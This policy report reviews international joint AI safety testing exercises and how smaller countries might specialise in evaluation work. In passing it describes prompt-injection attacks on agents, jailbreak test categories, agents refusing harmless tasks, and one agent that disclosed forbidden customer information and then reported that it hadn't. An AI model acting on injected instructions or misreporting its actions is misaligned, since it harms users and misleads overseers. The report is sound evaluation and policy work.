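Smaller partners have worked on joint tests since 2024, so there is a record of what they can supply. The Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and Singapore and South Korea published a two-country test in June 2026. Britain and the United States also test models together, but on very different terms.

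### A trial run in November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a trial of the process, with input from other members. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, so they didn't need a lab's permission.

The institutes chose three public tests. One had school maths problems, another checked whether Llama would invent answers to questions that a text didn't answer, and the third covered fourteen languages. The first two were probably too easy to show differences between good models. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

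On the maths test, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the British got 94.8% and the Americans 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. The differences came from how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much each team let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On the reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 for the British to 82.7 for the Americans, who had spent more time refining their instructions to the model.

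The Americans ran the language test alone. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But the testers had given the model worked examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, which may have lowered its scores in those languages. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer. This was an early sign that smaller partners could supply language skills the American institute lacked.

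### Ten languages in February 2025

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether another model can be trusted to grade the answers. Singapore and Japan led the language tests. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain also took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Most came from American benchmarks, but 48 came from a Japanese research institute's dataset.

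The members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages using its own software, Moonshot. A third model graded the responses, and speakers of each language checked its grades. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems.

Translation required more than language skills. Canada's team used a machine translator for Cantonese and had to correct its output heavily because it kept switching to Mandarin. The team also found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

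Britain led a separate pair of hacking tests on Mistral Large. One used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and the other used 13,000 prompts from a French government benchmark. Testers ran each item ten times, producing 130,000 results for the French benchmark and 800 for Cybench across English and Korean. Japan compared Cybench results in Japanese and English, and the United States helped with the analysis. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes all this work but gives no scores for the hacking tests.

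Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) acknowledge clear weaknesses in the language results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The results come from a single run per language, most languages had few reviewers, and some had only part of the test set.

### AI agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. The same nine members took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader of the exercise.

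The United States is not on the published list of participants. It had been the Network's first chair, but after the change of administration and the Paris summit in February, the chairmanship was left open until July, according to slides from Korea AISI. The United States hadn't left the Network, though. The hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States as attending the July meeting where the Network published the results. None of these accounts explains why the United States didn't take part in the testing.

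To test for fraud and leaks, the members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, for a total of about 2,800 runs. Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, an attack called prompt injection. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle, for example by posting a password along with some tweets.

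Most tasks came from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and France contributed 13 from an existing public set. Members also had to translate parts of the simulated tools. This was harder than translating the tasks, because a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the matching tool.

The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of its tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. A fail didn't always mean the agent had done something dangerous, because agents also failed for refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, for being unable to finish one. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the tools were simulated, that agents sometimes noticed this,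 and that the results come from a single run.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two more open-weight models. They ran each of the 119 tasks ten times, changing one setting at a time to see what affected the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could process in an attempt made almost no difference. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, worsened one model's results, but the detailed analysis and the summary of findings differ on which one.

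Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse these tests. In one task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the scores may understate their hacking ability.

### Do safeguards weaken outside English?

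In the February exercise, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. Results varied only slightly by language. For both models, every language was within about 10–15% of the English result.

The models were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. The Korean reviewers found 98 cases where an attack worked in Korean but not in English, and 29 where it worked in English but not in Korean. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

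The July exercise found no consistent pattern. The larger agent did somewhat better in English overall, but the smaller one didn't. Korea's team again found a clear gap. Of the 239 pairs of English and Korean runs it compared, 50 passed only in English and 9 passed only in Korean.

Canada's work on Farsi shows why someone has to read the test runs. Prompt injection worked less often in Farsi than in English, but the agents also failed to operate their tools more often in Farsi and often left harmful tasks half finished. The Canadian reviewers concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become more dangerous as their Farsi improved.

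Both exercises also measured how often the automated judges disagreed with people. In February, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean. The most common disagreement was over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge had accepted. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the judge accepted a response that mentioned legal concerns but explained what the test would need, although the human reviewer did not.

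Agents were harder to judge. In July, the two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of runs on average, and on about 40% of Swahili runs, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Kenya's reviewers passed only 35% of the Swahili runs, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them about as often as the two models did.

The judges were usually too lenient, but not always. When Japan's team checked 25 Japanese tasks in which someone tried to steal data by prompt injection, they passed one agent on 19 of them, while the judge passed it on only 7. The judge's results made that agent look much easier to attack than it was.

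Human reviewers can be inconsistent too. In February, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. This inconsistency accounts for some of the measured disagreement, but Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote.

### Singapore and South Korea in 2026

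There is no public sign of a fourth exercise by the whole Network. AISI lists none among its posts up to late October 2026, and the July meeting in Seoul produced guidance and papers instead. But Singapore and South Korea followed up on a problem from the third exercise, that agents can leak sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them.

Each institute wrote six office or customer-service scenarios. In one of Singapore's, an assistant had to send meeting notes to everyone who attended but leave out a remark about possibly suing the other company. In one of Korea's, an agent had to pass a customer's order to two business partners who were allowed to see different details. Both institutes ran all twelve scenarios ten times on each of three models, for a combined total of 720 runs. They used the same grading rules but built their test systems separately, to see whether using different systems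 changed the results.

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report that the best model handled Singapore's scenarios both correctly and safely in 58.3% of runs on Singapore's system and 35% on Korea's. The model was almost perfectly safe in these scenarios on both systems, so most of the gap came from how often it completed the tasks correctly.

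Agents that did the job well could still leak data. In one scenario, a customer whose laptop was late pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices. On Singapore's system, two of the models met every requirement for handling the order but had a safety failure in every run. In another scenario, an agent noted that it mustn't tell a customer about the internal warnings on their account, told them anyway, and then reported that it hadn't.

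The study has weaknesses. The same model played the customer and graded the agents, and people checked only a tenth of the runs. The simulated customer sometimes invented facts, which could send a run off course. Still, two institutes from countries without a leading lab designed and ran a useful test without American or British staff. They used all three models through APIs, and nothing in the study suggests that any of the models was unreleased.

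### What Britain and the United States test together

In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. On 19 November they published a joint pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Network held its first meeting the next day and discussed how well Llama did school maths. A joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

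These tests depended on things that most Network members didn't have. In September 2025, UK AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it the "in-depth model access" it needed, including tools and details of safeguards that weren't public. Companies also value what governments know about security threats. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, about its 2026 agreements with both institutes, argues that combining government expertise with the company's own experience makes national security risks easier to manage.

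UK AISI and CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3 shows that access to American models helps even in evaluating a Chinese one, because it provides a comparison. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In the browser test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. UK AISI and CAISI had run the closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off.

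A Korean or Canadian institute with good hacking specialists might have been able to measure Kimi K3's performance on its own. It probably couldn't have produced the figures for the American models, because their public versions have the safeguards switched on. Without those figures, the institute could have said that Kimi K3 was dangerous, but not how far it was behind the American models.

### Who supplied what, and who paid

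| Member | Main contributions | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Helped lead all three exercises; Moonshot software; ran most language tests; half the 2026 scenarios | Gave the others results to review and a common way to review them |
| Japan | Helped lead the second exercise; part of the test set; Japanese translation and review | Found large errors by the automated judges |
| South Korea | Korean translation and review; extra runs with other settings and models; half the 2026 scenarios | Found weaker resistance to attacks in Korean |
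| Canada | Cantonese and Farsi translation and review | Showed that a good Farsi score reflected poor ability |
| Kenya | Swahili translation and review; ten fraud tasks | Found that the judges were unreliable in Swahili |
| Australia | Mandarin translation and review; repeat runs; hacking tests | Added checks and shared the work |
| France | French translation and review; hacking benchmark; 13 fraud tasks; another way to instruct the judge | No published scores from the hacking benchmark |
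| European Union | Hacking tests and analysis | Shared the work |
| United Kingdom | Led the hacking tests; Inspect software; statistical methods | Let teams run and compare the same hacking tests |
| United States | Helped lead the first exercise; analysis for the second; Cybench code for the third | Helped find the errors in the first exercise |

None of the published accounts gives a budget for the exercises, and the $11 million announced at the Network's launch was for other research. Each government probably paid its own staff, and Singapore probably paid for most of the language runs.

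A small institute can draw on specialists it doesn't employ. For both the second and third exercises, Australia used researchers from its national science agency, a university and three private organisations. A negotiator who wants to make a similar offer should find out what these people cost and whether they would be available again, because the published pages don't include either detail.

### What the contributions were worth

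Review by native speakers changed the findings more than any other contribution. The United States helped identify the need for it in the first exercise, and later exercises showed that automated judges couldn't replace it. The judges made different errors in different languages, so a correction for Japanese wouldn't necessarily help with Swahili. A partner can therefore keep supplying these reviews without immediately making itself unnecessary, although better judge models would make them less valuable.

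Singapore designed and ran the language tests and wrote the instructions for reviewers, which gave it a lot of influence over what the Network measured. Its contribution was harder to replace than a single language, such as Kenya's Swahili, because without Singapore the other members might have had no language tests at all.

Other contributions had less visible effect. Kenya's ten fraud tasks were a small part of the set and have no separate published results. France's hacking benchmark accounted for most of the runs in the second exercise but has no published findings. Korea found that changing the temperature setting made no significant difference to one agent's safety, which is useful to other testers. This work was more than symbolic, but a negotiator couldn't use it to show that the Americans would have lost something without it.

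The United States took little part in the joint tests after the first one, and the other partners continued without it. This shows that smaller partners can do useful joint work without American leadership. It also shows that the United States didn't need a formal role, especially since it could read the published results for free.

There is no public evidence that any smaller partner got better access to unreleased models by taking part in these exercises. The tests used open-weight models or closed ones that seem to have been available already, so the labs had no reason to offer more. The skills used in the tests may still have helped a partner deal directly with a lab. For example, the Korean test data in South Korea's agreement with OpenAI is much like the material the country prepared for the Network.

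The way the Network published its results also made them harder for partners to use in bargaining. It hid which model got which score, and in the third exercise it didn't name the models at all. This probably made the faults easier to publish, but it means a partner can't point to a named model that its work made safer. AISI has that kind of evidence because the labs credit it in their own reports with finding specific vulnerabilities.

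## Choosing a risk area in which to specialise

The partners that were hardest to replace in the joint tests did something the others couldn't, such as judging answers in Swahili or designing the language tests. A smaller partner that wants something to trade should therefore probably specialise. Chatham House advises such countries to concentrate on one or two areas where they are already strong, and to exchange what they build for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. The advice is mainly about industry, but it suits testing too, because an institute with twenty people can't cover every risk.

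### Five criteria

1. Partners need the work. Ideally, someone at a lab or in a partner government has asked for it. Otherwise the institute should be able to name a problem of theirs that it would solve.

2. Few others can supply it. The competition includes the labs, which can hire contractors, as well as other governments.

3. The institute can do it without early access. If it can't, the White House can stop the work with a request to a lab, and the country loses its bargaining asset just when it needs one.

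4. The country can protect the information. Test questions about nerve agents, weak points in a power grid and patients' records all do harm if they leak. Even harmless questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data.

5. It stays useful as models improve. A test that every new model passes soon has nothing left to find.

Two older cases, one about viruses and one about nuclear tests, show how much these criteria matter.

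### Indonesia's bird-flu samples

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird-flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's laboratory network used the samples to track dangerous strains, and drug companies used them to make vaccines. Fidler (2008) explains in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and that others had sought patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia argued that developing countries were giving away the raw material for products they couldn't afford.

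The samples were hard to do without. By 16 February 2007 Indonesia had recorded 81 human cases and 63 deaths, more deaths than any other country, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* warned that it might stop again if talks went badly. The talks took more than four years and produced the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

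Kamradt-Scott and Lee thought, in *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, that poorer countries gained very little. Negotiators dropped seasonal flu from the deal, and most of its text describes what governments and companies "should" do. The main concessions came from companies. Those inside the WHO's network had to pay half its running costs, and those outside it had to offer 10% of their medicines and diagnostics at more affordable prices.

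The framework looks better fifteen years later. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million in contributions and more than 100 supply agreements, which together secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. These agreements are legally binding, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*, but nobody will know how well they work until the next flu pandemic.

Indonesia had bargaining power because only it could collect the flu strains infecting its own people. Flu viruses mutate, so old samples could not replace new ones. Test questions in Indonesian are much easier to replace, because OpenAI can hire Indonesian speakers in California. Reports of AI failures in Indonesian hospitals would be harder to replace, more like the virus samples.

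Refusing to share also works less well for test results. An institute that did not disclose a dangerous fault would leave its own citizens exposed to it. The WHO had to keep negotiating because it relied on its members' cooperation, but a lab could do without one country's findings.

Scarcity may not be a reliable source of leverage, even for viruses. Governments are negotiating a wider system for sharing pathogens, with a target date of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) warned the negotiators that making benefits a condition of access doesn't give them dependable leverage when companies can get pathogens elsewhere. Love thinks governments have more leverage when they decide whether a company may sell its product.

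### Norway's seismic station

Norway came to specialise in detecting nuclear tests because of its geology. In 1968 it agreed with the United States to build a large array of ground sensors in the south-east, where the rock was good for recording Soviet tests. The Americans paid to build and run the array, and the agreement allowed open sharing of the data. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked for NORSAR, the institute that operated the array, recount the institute's history in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

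NORSAR's best-known contribution was to the debate over the size of Soviet explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of breaking it. They estimated the size of explosions mainly from the first seismic waves to arrive. The old, stable rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries these waves more efficiently than the younger rock under the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion could look much bigger than it was.

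NORSAR's scientists measured a different kind of wave, from 4,000 kilometres away, and got more reliable estimates. In 1988 the two superpowers each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. NORSAR immediately reported an estimate for the Soviet explosion that was consistent with the treaty limit, and Ringdal and colleagues say the controversy then faded. After the Cold War, a comparison with American and Soviet records found that NORSAR hadn't missed a test, according to Lodgaard.

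NORSAR lacked the money to host a data centre for the global monitoring trials of 1984 and 1991, so it concentrated on getting the best results from individual arrays. When the Americans decided in 1976 to shrink the original array, NORSAR's staff worked with American scientists on a new, much smaller type. The first opened in 1985 and became a model for stations in other countries.

NORSAR eventually lost much of its American funding because its work had succeeded. In 1993 Congress decided that the Pentagon's research agency should put less emphasis on developing arrays, because the technology was now mature, largely thanks to NORSAR. Norway's foreign ministry rejected a request for ten million kroner a year, then paid for narrower work under a contract that grew from about 2 million kroner in 1995 to 8 million in 1998. A smaller partner should plan for what happens when its main customer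 considers the problem solved.

Norway's geological advantage has no real equivalent in AI. Seismic waves reached Norway whether or not Moscow agreed, but outsiders can test a closed model only if the lab allows it. The nearest equivalent is a released model that any customer can test. A lab can also copy a country's test questions and hire away its testers, whereas no one could copy or take Norway's bedrock.

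### Five candidates for ordinary testing

**Failures in local languages and cultures** are the easiest subject to start with. South Korea's safety institute and the telecoms company KT already have suitable tests. The institute can test released models and has little to protect except the questions. The main doubts are whether the expertise is scarce, since labs can hire native speakers, and how long the work will stay useful, since models keep getting better at languages. A narrower subject, such as how Korean nurses abbreviate prescriptions, is safer because far fewer people know it than can judge whether a model's Korean is polite.

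**Attacks on electricity, ports, finance or telecoms** matter to every partner. Estonia hosts NATO's cyber defence centre, which runs Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which national teams defend simulated networks and infrastructure against live attacks. There are many general hacking tests but few realistic copies of a port's control systems. An institute could run open-weight models against such a copy without early access, though these models would be some months behind the best closed ones.

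Secrecy is the main difficulty. An attacker could use an accurate copy of a power grid to find where to strike, which limits how much a country can share. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Countries that use the same make of port crane could perhaps share one test system without revealing much about their own ports.

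**Biological risk** suits a country with strong laboratories, such as Switzerland, whose Spiez Laboratory specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Partners need this work badly, but it depends more on early access than the other subjects do and requires cleared staff and secure premises. Britain's new £100 million biosecurity lab will also make the skills less scarce. If an AI lab were willing to share a model's answers, Swiss scientists might still help by judging whether the instructions would work in a real laboratory.

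**Fraud and scams** change quickly, so reports of them go out of date and need replacing, much like Indonesia's virus samples. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre collects reports from the public and works with banks and phone companies. After removing victims' details, an institute could use such reports to test whether released models will help with the latest scams. American demand is the weak point, because CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Labs may be more interested, and so may the other Network members, which included fraud in their 2025 tests.

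**Incident data from public services** are the hardest for anyone else to supply. Since 2004, Danish law has obliged health staff to report mistakes that harm patients or could have done so. If these reports also recorded whether an AI system was involved, Denmark would learn things that a lab couldn't find out alone, such as whether a patient took the wrong dose after a model produced text that the lab may already have on record.

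This work needs no early access and becomes more useful as hospitals adopt more AI. However, a small country may have few serious incidents to report, and staff won't always know that AI played a part. Privacy law may also limit the country to sharing summaries.

### Verification and the honest broker

A sixth candidate is technology for checking that countries keep their promises about AI. If an agreement capped the computing power that anyone could use to train a new model, for example, each country would want to know that the others were complying. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* describes modifying chips so that others can verify how their owners use them. Another approach is to monitor a data centre's electricity use. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* reports early results suggesting that patterns in power use can help distinguish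 training from other computing.

Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on verification and that less than £15 million has been spent on it, so even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Milton runs a company that develops verification tools and acknowledges the conflict of interest. The work doesn't require early access to models, and much of it can be done in public.

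Demand for such tools is harder to judge. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. But the tools would serve an agreement that doesn't exist yet. The nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature 28 years after Norway made its deal with the Americans, and it still hasn't entered into force.

A country without frontier labs has an advantage as a verifier because it has no lab to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. The Lowy Institute makes this case for Australia, which hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test ban and has a government office for nuclear and chemical safeguards. Australia also has an AI Safety Institute, funded with A$29.9 million over four years, but the institute has no explicit mandate for verification and no link to the safeguards office.

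Cavanaugh and Camilleri see Britain's AISI as an honest broker in highly technical subjects, because it has the talent and doesn't belong to either AI superpower. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits the institute with giving Britain a standing "that capital cannot buy". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that it keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China, though its position is delicate.

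Chinese officials could reasonably object that a close American ally isn't neutral. AISI works with British intelligence, depends on access that the White House can interrupt, and has assessed a Chinese model jointly with CAISI. The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally because of its alliance with the US, and this must be at least as true of Britain.

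Norway's experience partly answers the objection. Norway was a NATO member with an American-funded station, yet Soviet experts came to see the technology in 1987, and NORSAR's director was scientific secretary of the international expert group in Geneva. Other countries could check the data, and NORSAR's most famous finding supported the Soviet Union against American suspicions. The test-ban treaty also lets member states judge possible violations themselves, so they don't have to accept Norway's conclusions.

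An American ally could similarly earn trust by building tools that Chinese engineers could take apart and test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the joint nuclear experiment of 1988 as a precedent for rivals working together on such methods. Britain has relevant experience. Milton recalls that it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1990 to test whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

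Sending British inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be much harder, because China would have to trust the people as well as the tools. Inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore would probably be more acceptable. Singapore has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* uses this as an example of what such countries can do.

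### A worked example

A hypothetical country of five million people has a testing institute with twenty staff. Few people abroad speak the country's language, one company runs its electricity grid, and one of its universities has a good virology laboratory. The institute has no staff with security clearance and nowhere secure to keep dangerous material. It scores three possible subjects from 0 to 5 on each criterion, where 0 is a complete failure, and multiplies each subject's scores.

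| Subject | Partners need it | Few others can supply it | No early access needed | Can protect the information | Stays useful | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language failures in healthcare | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 720 |
| Attacks on the electricity grid | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 288 |
| Biological risk | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Language scores only 3 for need because one lab has shown interest but no American official has. The grid scores 2 for protection because the electricity company would share its plans but the institute's computers aren't secure enough to hold the most sensitive ones. Biology scores 0 because the institute couldn't safely store even its own test questions.

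Multiplying the scores stops a strength on one criterion from hiding a failure on another. No responsible partner, however much it wanted the results, would send dangerous material to an institute that couldn't protect it. Work that nobody needs, or that the institute can't begin without a model it doesn't have, is also worth nothing in a negotiation. If the institute added the scores instead, the totals would be 19, 16 and 15, and biology would look almost as good as the grid.

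It also shows which weakness to fix first. Raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the product by only a quarter. If the government built a secure facility and got clearance for six of the staff, biology might score 3 for protection and 450 overall, which would put it ahead of the grid. But this would commit almost a third of the institute's staff before the institute had produced any results.

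All of these scores are guesses, and the ranking can depend on one of them. If labs turned out to have little interest in the country's language, the need score would fall from 3 to 1 and the product to 240, below the grid's score. Before it commits, the institute should ask two or three labs and CAISI what they would do with the results. If language still comes first, twelve people could work on it, with nurses and pharmacists on loan from hospitals. Five could keep up general testing skills, and three could handle legal matters, data protection and administration.

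### Signs of a bad choice

Governments are often tempted to choose a speciality for prestige. A minister may prefer studying bioweapons risks to studying hospital bookings because the work sounds more important, or may want the country's institute to look like Britain's. One warning sign is that officials can't name anyone who would use the results, even though they can explain the choice to a newspaper.

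It's also a bad sign if a lab could do the same work with ten contractors in a month. A lab could probably produce a fixed set of 500 translated questions that way, but it couldn't reproduce a steady supply of incident reports from a country's hospitals. The lab could also hire the institute's staff. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain. A small institute could lose its whole speciality if three people left for better salaries.

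Some work is hard to copy but still goes unused. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that governments, companies and researchers depend on AISI's evaluations of more than 30 frontier models. A small institute can't expect that much attention, but after a year or so it should be able to name a fault that a lab fixed or a purchase that a ministry changed because of its work. If it can't, it should consider another risk area.

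### Is language testing a junior role?

Some officials will object that language testing is junior work that larger partners hand to smaller ones, and that it brings no access. The record so far mostly supports them, since the joint tests don't seem to have brought anyone better access. A country that mainly wants to test a model with reduced biological safeguards probably won't get one by offering language testing.

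How junior a country's role is depends partly on the country itself. Singapore, for example, led the language tests. Norway began in a junior role, hosting a station that the Americans had proposed and paid for, but seventeen years later it opened an array that other countries copied.

Iceland, a country of fewer than 400,000 people, got early use of a leading model by offering help with its language, which is somewhat encouraging for other small countries. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it presented the Icelandic government as one of its early partners. Volunteers working with the Icelandic company Miðeind were helping to improve the model's Icelandic, and had evidently started before the public could use it. However, they weren't testing safety, and the White House wasn't yet asking labs to hold models back from foreigners.

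A country can also ask for something easier to grant than early access, such as a named engineer at the lab who has to respond to its reports. If it is mainly worried about language faults, a promise to fix them quickly may be more useful to it than early access.

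## Choosing evaluation methods suited to a country that imports AI

Labs and the largest institutes put much of their effort into finding out what a model could do at its most dangerous. An importing country cares about that too, but its ministries usually want to know something more practical, such as whether a product will give patients the wrong dose in Thai or send a bank customer's records to the wrong person. The country can test for these failures mostly with ordinary access, and it already has the nurses, bank clerks and native speakers it needs.

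A new institute could start by repeating a published test, then test in local languages, then test whole products, and leave AI agents until last. Each step reuses skills and materials from the one before. If a purchase is urgent, such as a system the health ministry is about to buy, the institute should test that system first, even if only roughly. The AI Security Institute reports that France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises small teams to work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. They can then begin with light tests to see whether a bigger one is worthwhile.

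### Repeating a published result

Reproducing a published evaluation result is good practice for a new team because it can check its score against the reported one. The institute needs a test whose questions, scoring rules and settings are public, and access to the version of the model used in the original evaluation. Staff run a handful of questions, read the transcripts and fix any faults, then run the full set and compare the scores.

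The two scores will nearly always differ a little. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to tell whether the gap is noise. Suppose a lab reports 90% correct on 500 questions and the institute gets 86% on a different 500 of the same kind. The standard errors, which show how much each score would typically vary with another sample of questions, are 1.3 and 1.6 points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.05 points. The four-point gap is 1.95 times that, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If both teams use the same questions, they can compare results question by question, which is usually more precise.

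*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40–60%. The paper uses a simple check, comparing two samples of answers from the same model, so any apparent difference must come from the test.

The institute either confirms the result or finds a discrepancy it can show to the lab. The usual mistake is to blame the model for a discrepancy caused by different software. A company hosting an open-weight model may also run it with less precise arithmetic or limit how much text it can process at once, which can lower its score.

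Repeating other people's work teaches the institute to run tests without help. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and the Network's three joint exercises. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, money or model access it needed had partial independence at most. Kenya, for example, wrote tasks for the joint exercises, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running the models. They count free credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. An institute should therefore pay for at least its core tests itself.

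### Testing in local languages

For this method, the institute needs a set of prompts, at least two native speakers and a written marking guide. In the Network's 2025 test of agents, most countries started with machine translation and had native speakers correct it. Singapore then ran the tests and sent the results back for marking, with the automated judges' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human reviewers. Members had asked for this separation after the previous exercise. Reviewers could also mark a case as impossible to assess, which is better than forcing them to guess.

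The evaluation measures the rate of unsafe answers in each language and produces examples that a lab's engineers can act on. The most common failure is a poor translation that tests something different from the original prompt.

Even a perfectly translated test covers only the problems its English-language authors thought of. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran an exercise in which people looked for cultural bias in AI systems. It covered ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the exercise as a model other countries could adopt and says it produced useful data for new benchmarks. A small institute could do something similar with a few dozen volunteers, then turn the faults they find into prompts for later tests.

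### Testing the whole product

A product's documents, filters and connections can cause faults that a test of the model alone would miss. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy.

Imagine a hospital assistant that drafts discharge letters. The institute needs access to the product as doctors use it, a few doctors' time, and several hundred realistic cases with patients' names removed. The work has five steps:

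1. Doctors and testers agree which failures matter. They might accept no wrong doses at all, but judge the clarity of the letters against those that doctors write unaided.
2. Testers copy the product's working set-up, including its filters and records system, and isolate it so that no test letter reaches a patient.
3. They run routine, rare and deliberately awkward cases.
4. Doctors mark the letters, while simple software checks for things like missing dates.
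5. Testers trace each serious fault to its source. If a dose is wrong, the product may have retrieved the wrong record, or the model may have misread the right one.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) calls the last step component testing. The hospital gets a list of faults to fix and a judgement on whether the product is ready. A clean result still leaves some doubt, because a product that gets one letter in 100 wrong has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a mistake.

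The most common problem with testing a copy of an AI product is that the copy differs from the live version, perhaps because it has no history of earlier conversations. The results are also hard to apply elsewhere, so a second hospital that uses the same model with a different records system needs its own test.

Singapore has tried this on a larger scale. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations that had built AI products with 16 specialist testing firms. One firm simulated large numbers of conversations with Changi Airport's virtual assistant. The foundation reports that another tested a product from the software company Tookitaki by adding errors to 100 ordinary queries or removing information from them. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf question sets, except to check for harmful content, according to the foundation's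 *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). An importing country therefore can't expect to download most of what it needs for this method.

### Testing agents on local software

An agent can do damage that a chatbot can't, such as emailing a tax file to a stranger. To test an agent, an institute needs working copies of local software, invented data and a set of everyday tasks. Singapore and South Korea's 2026 test shows how to do this with a small team.

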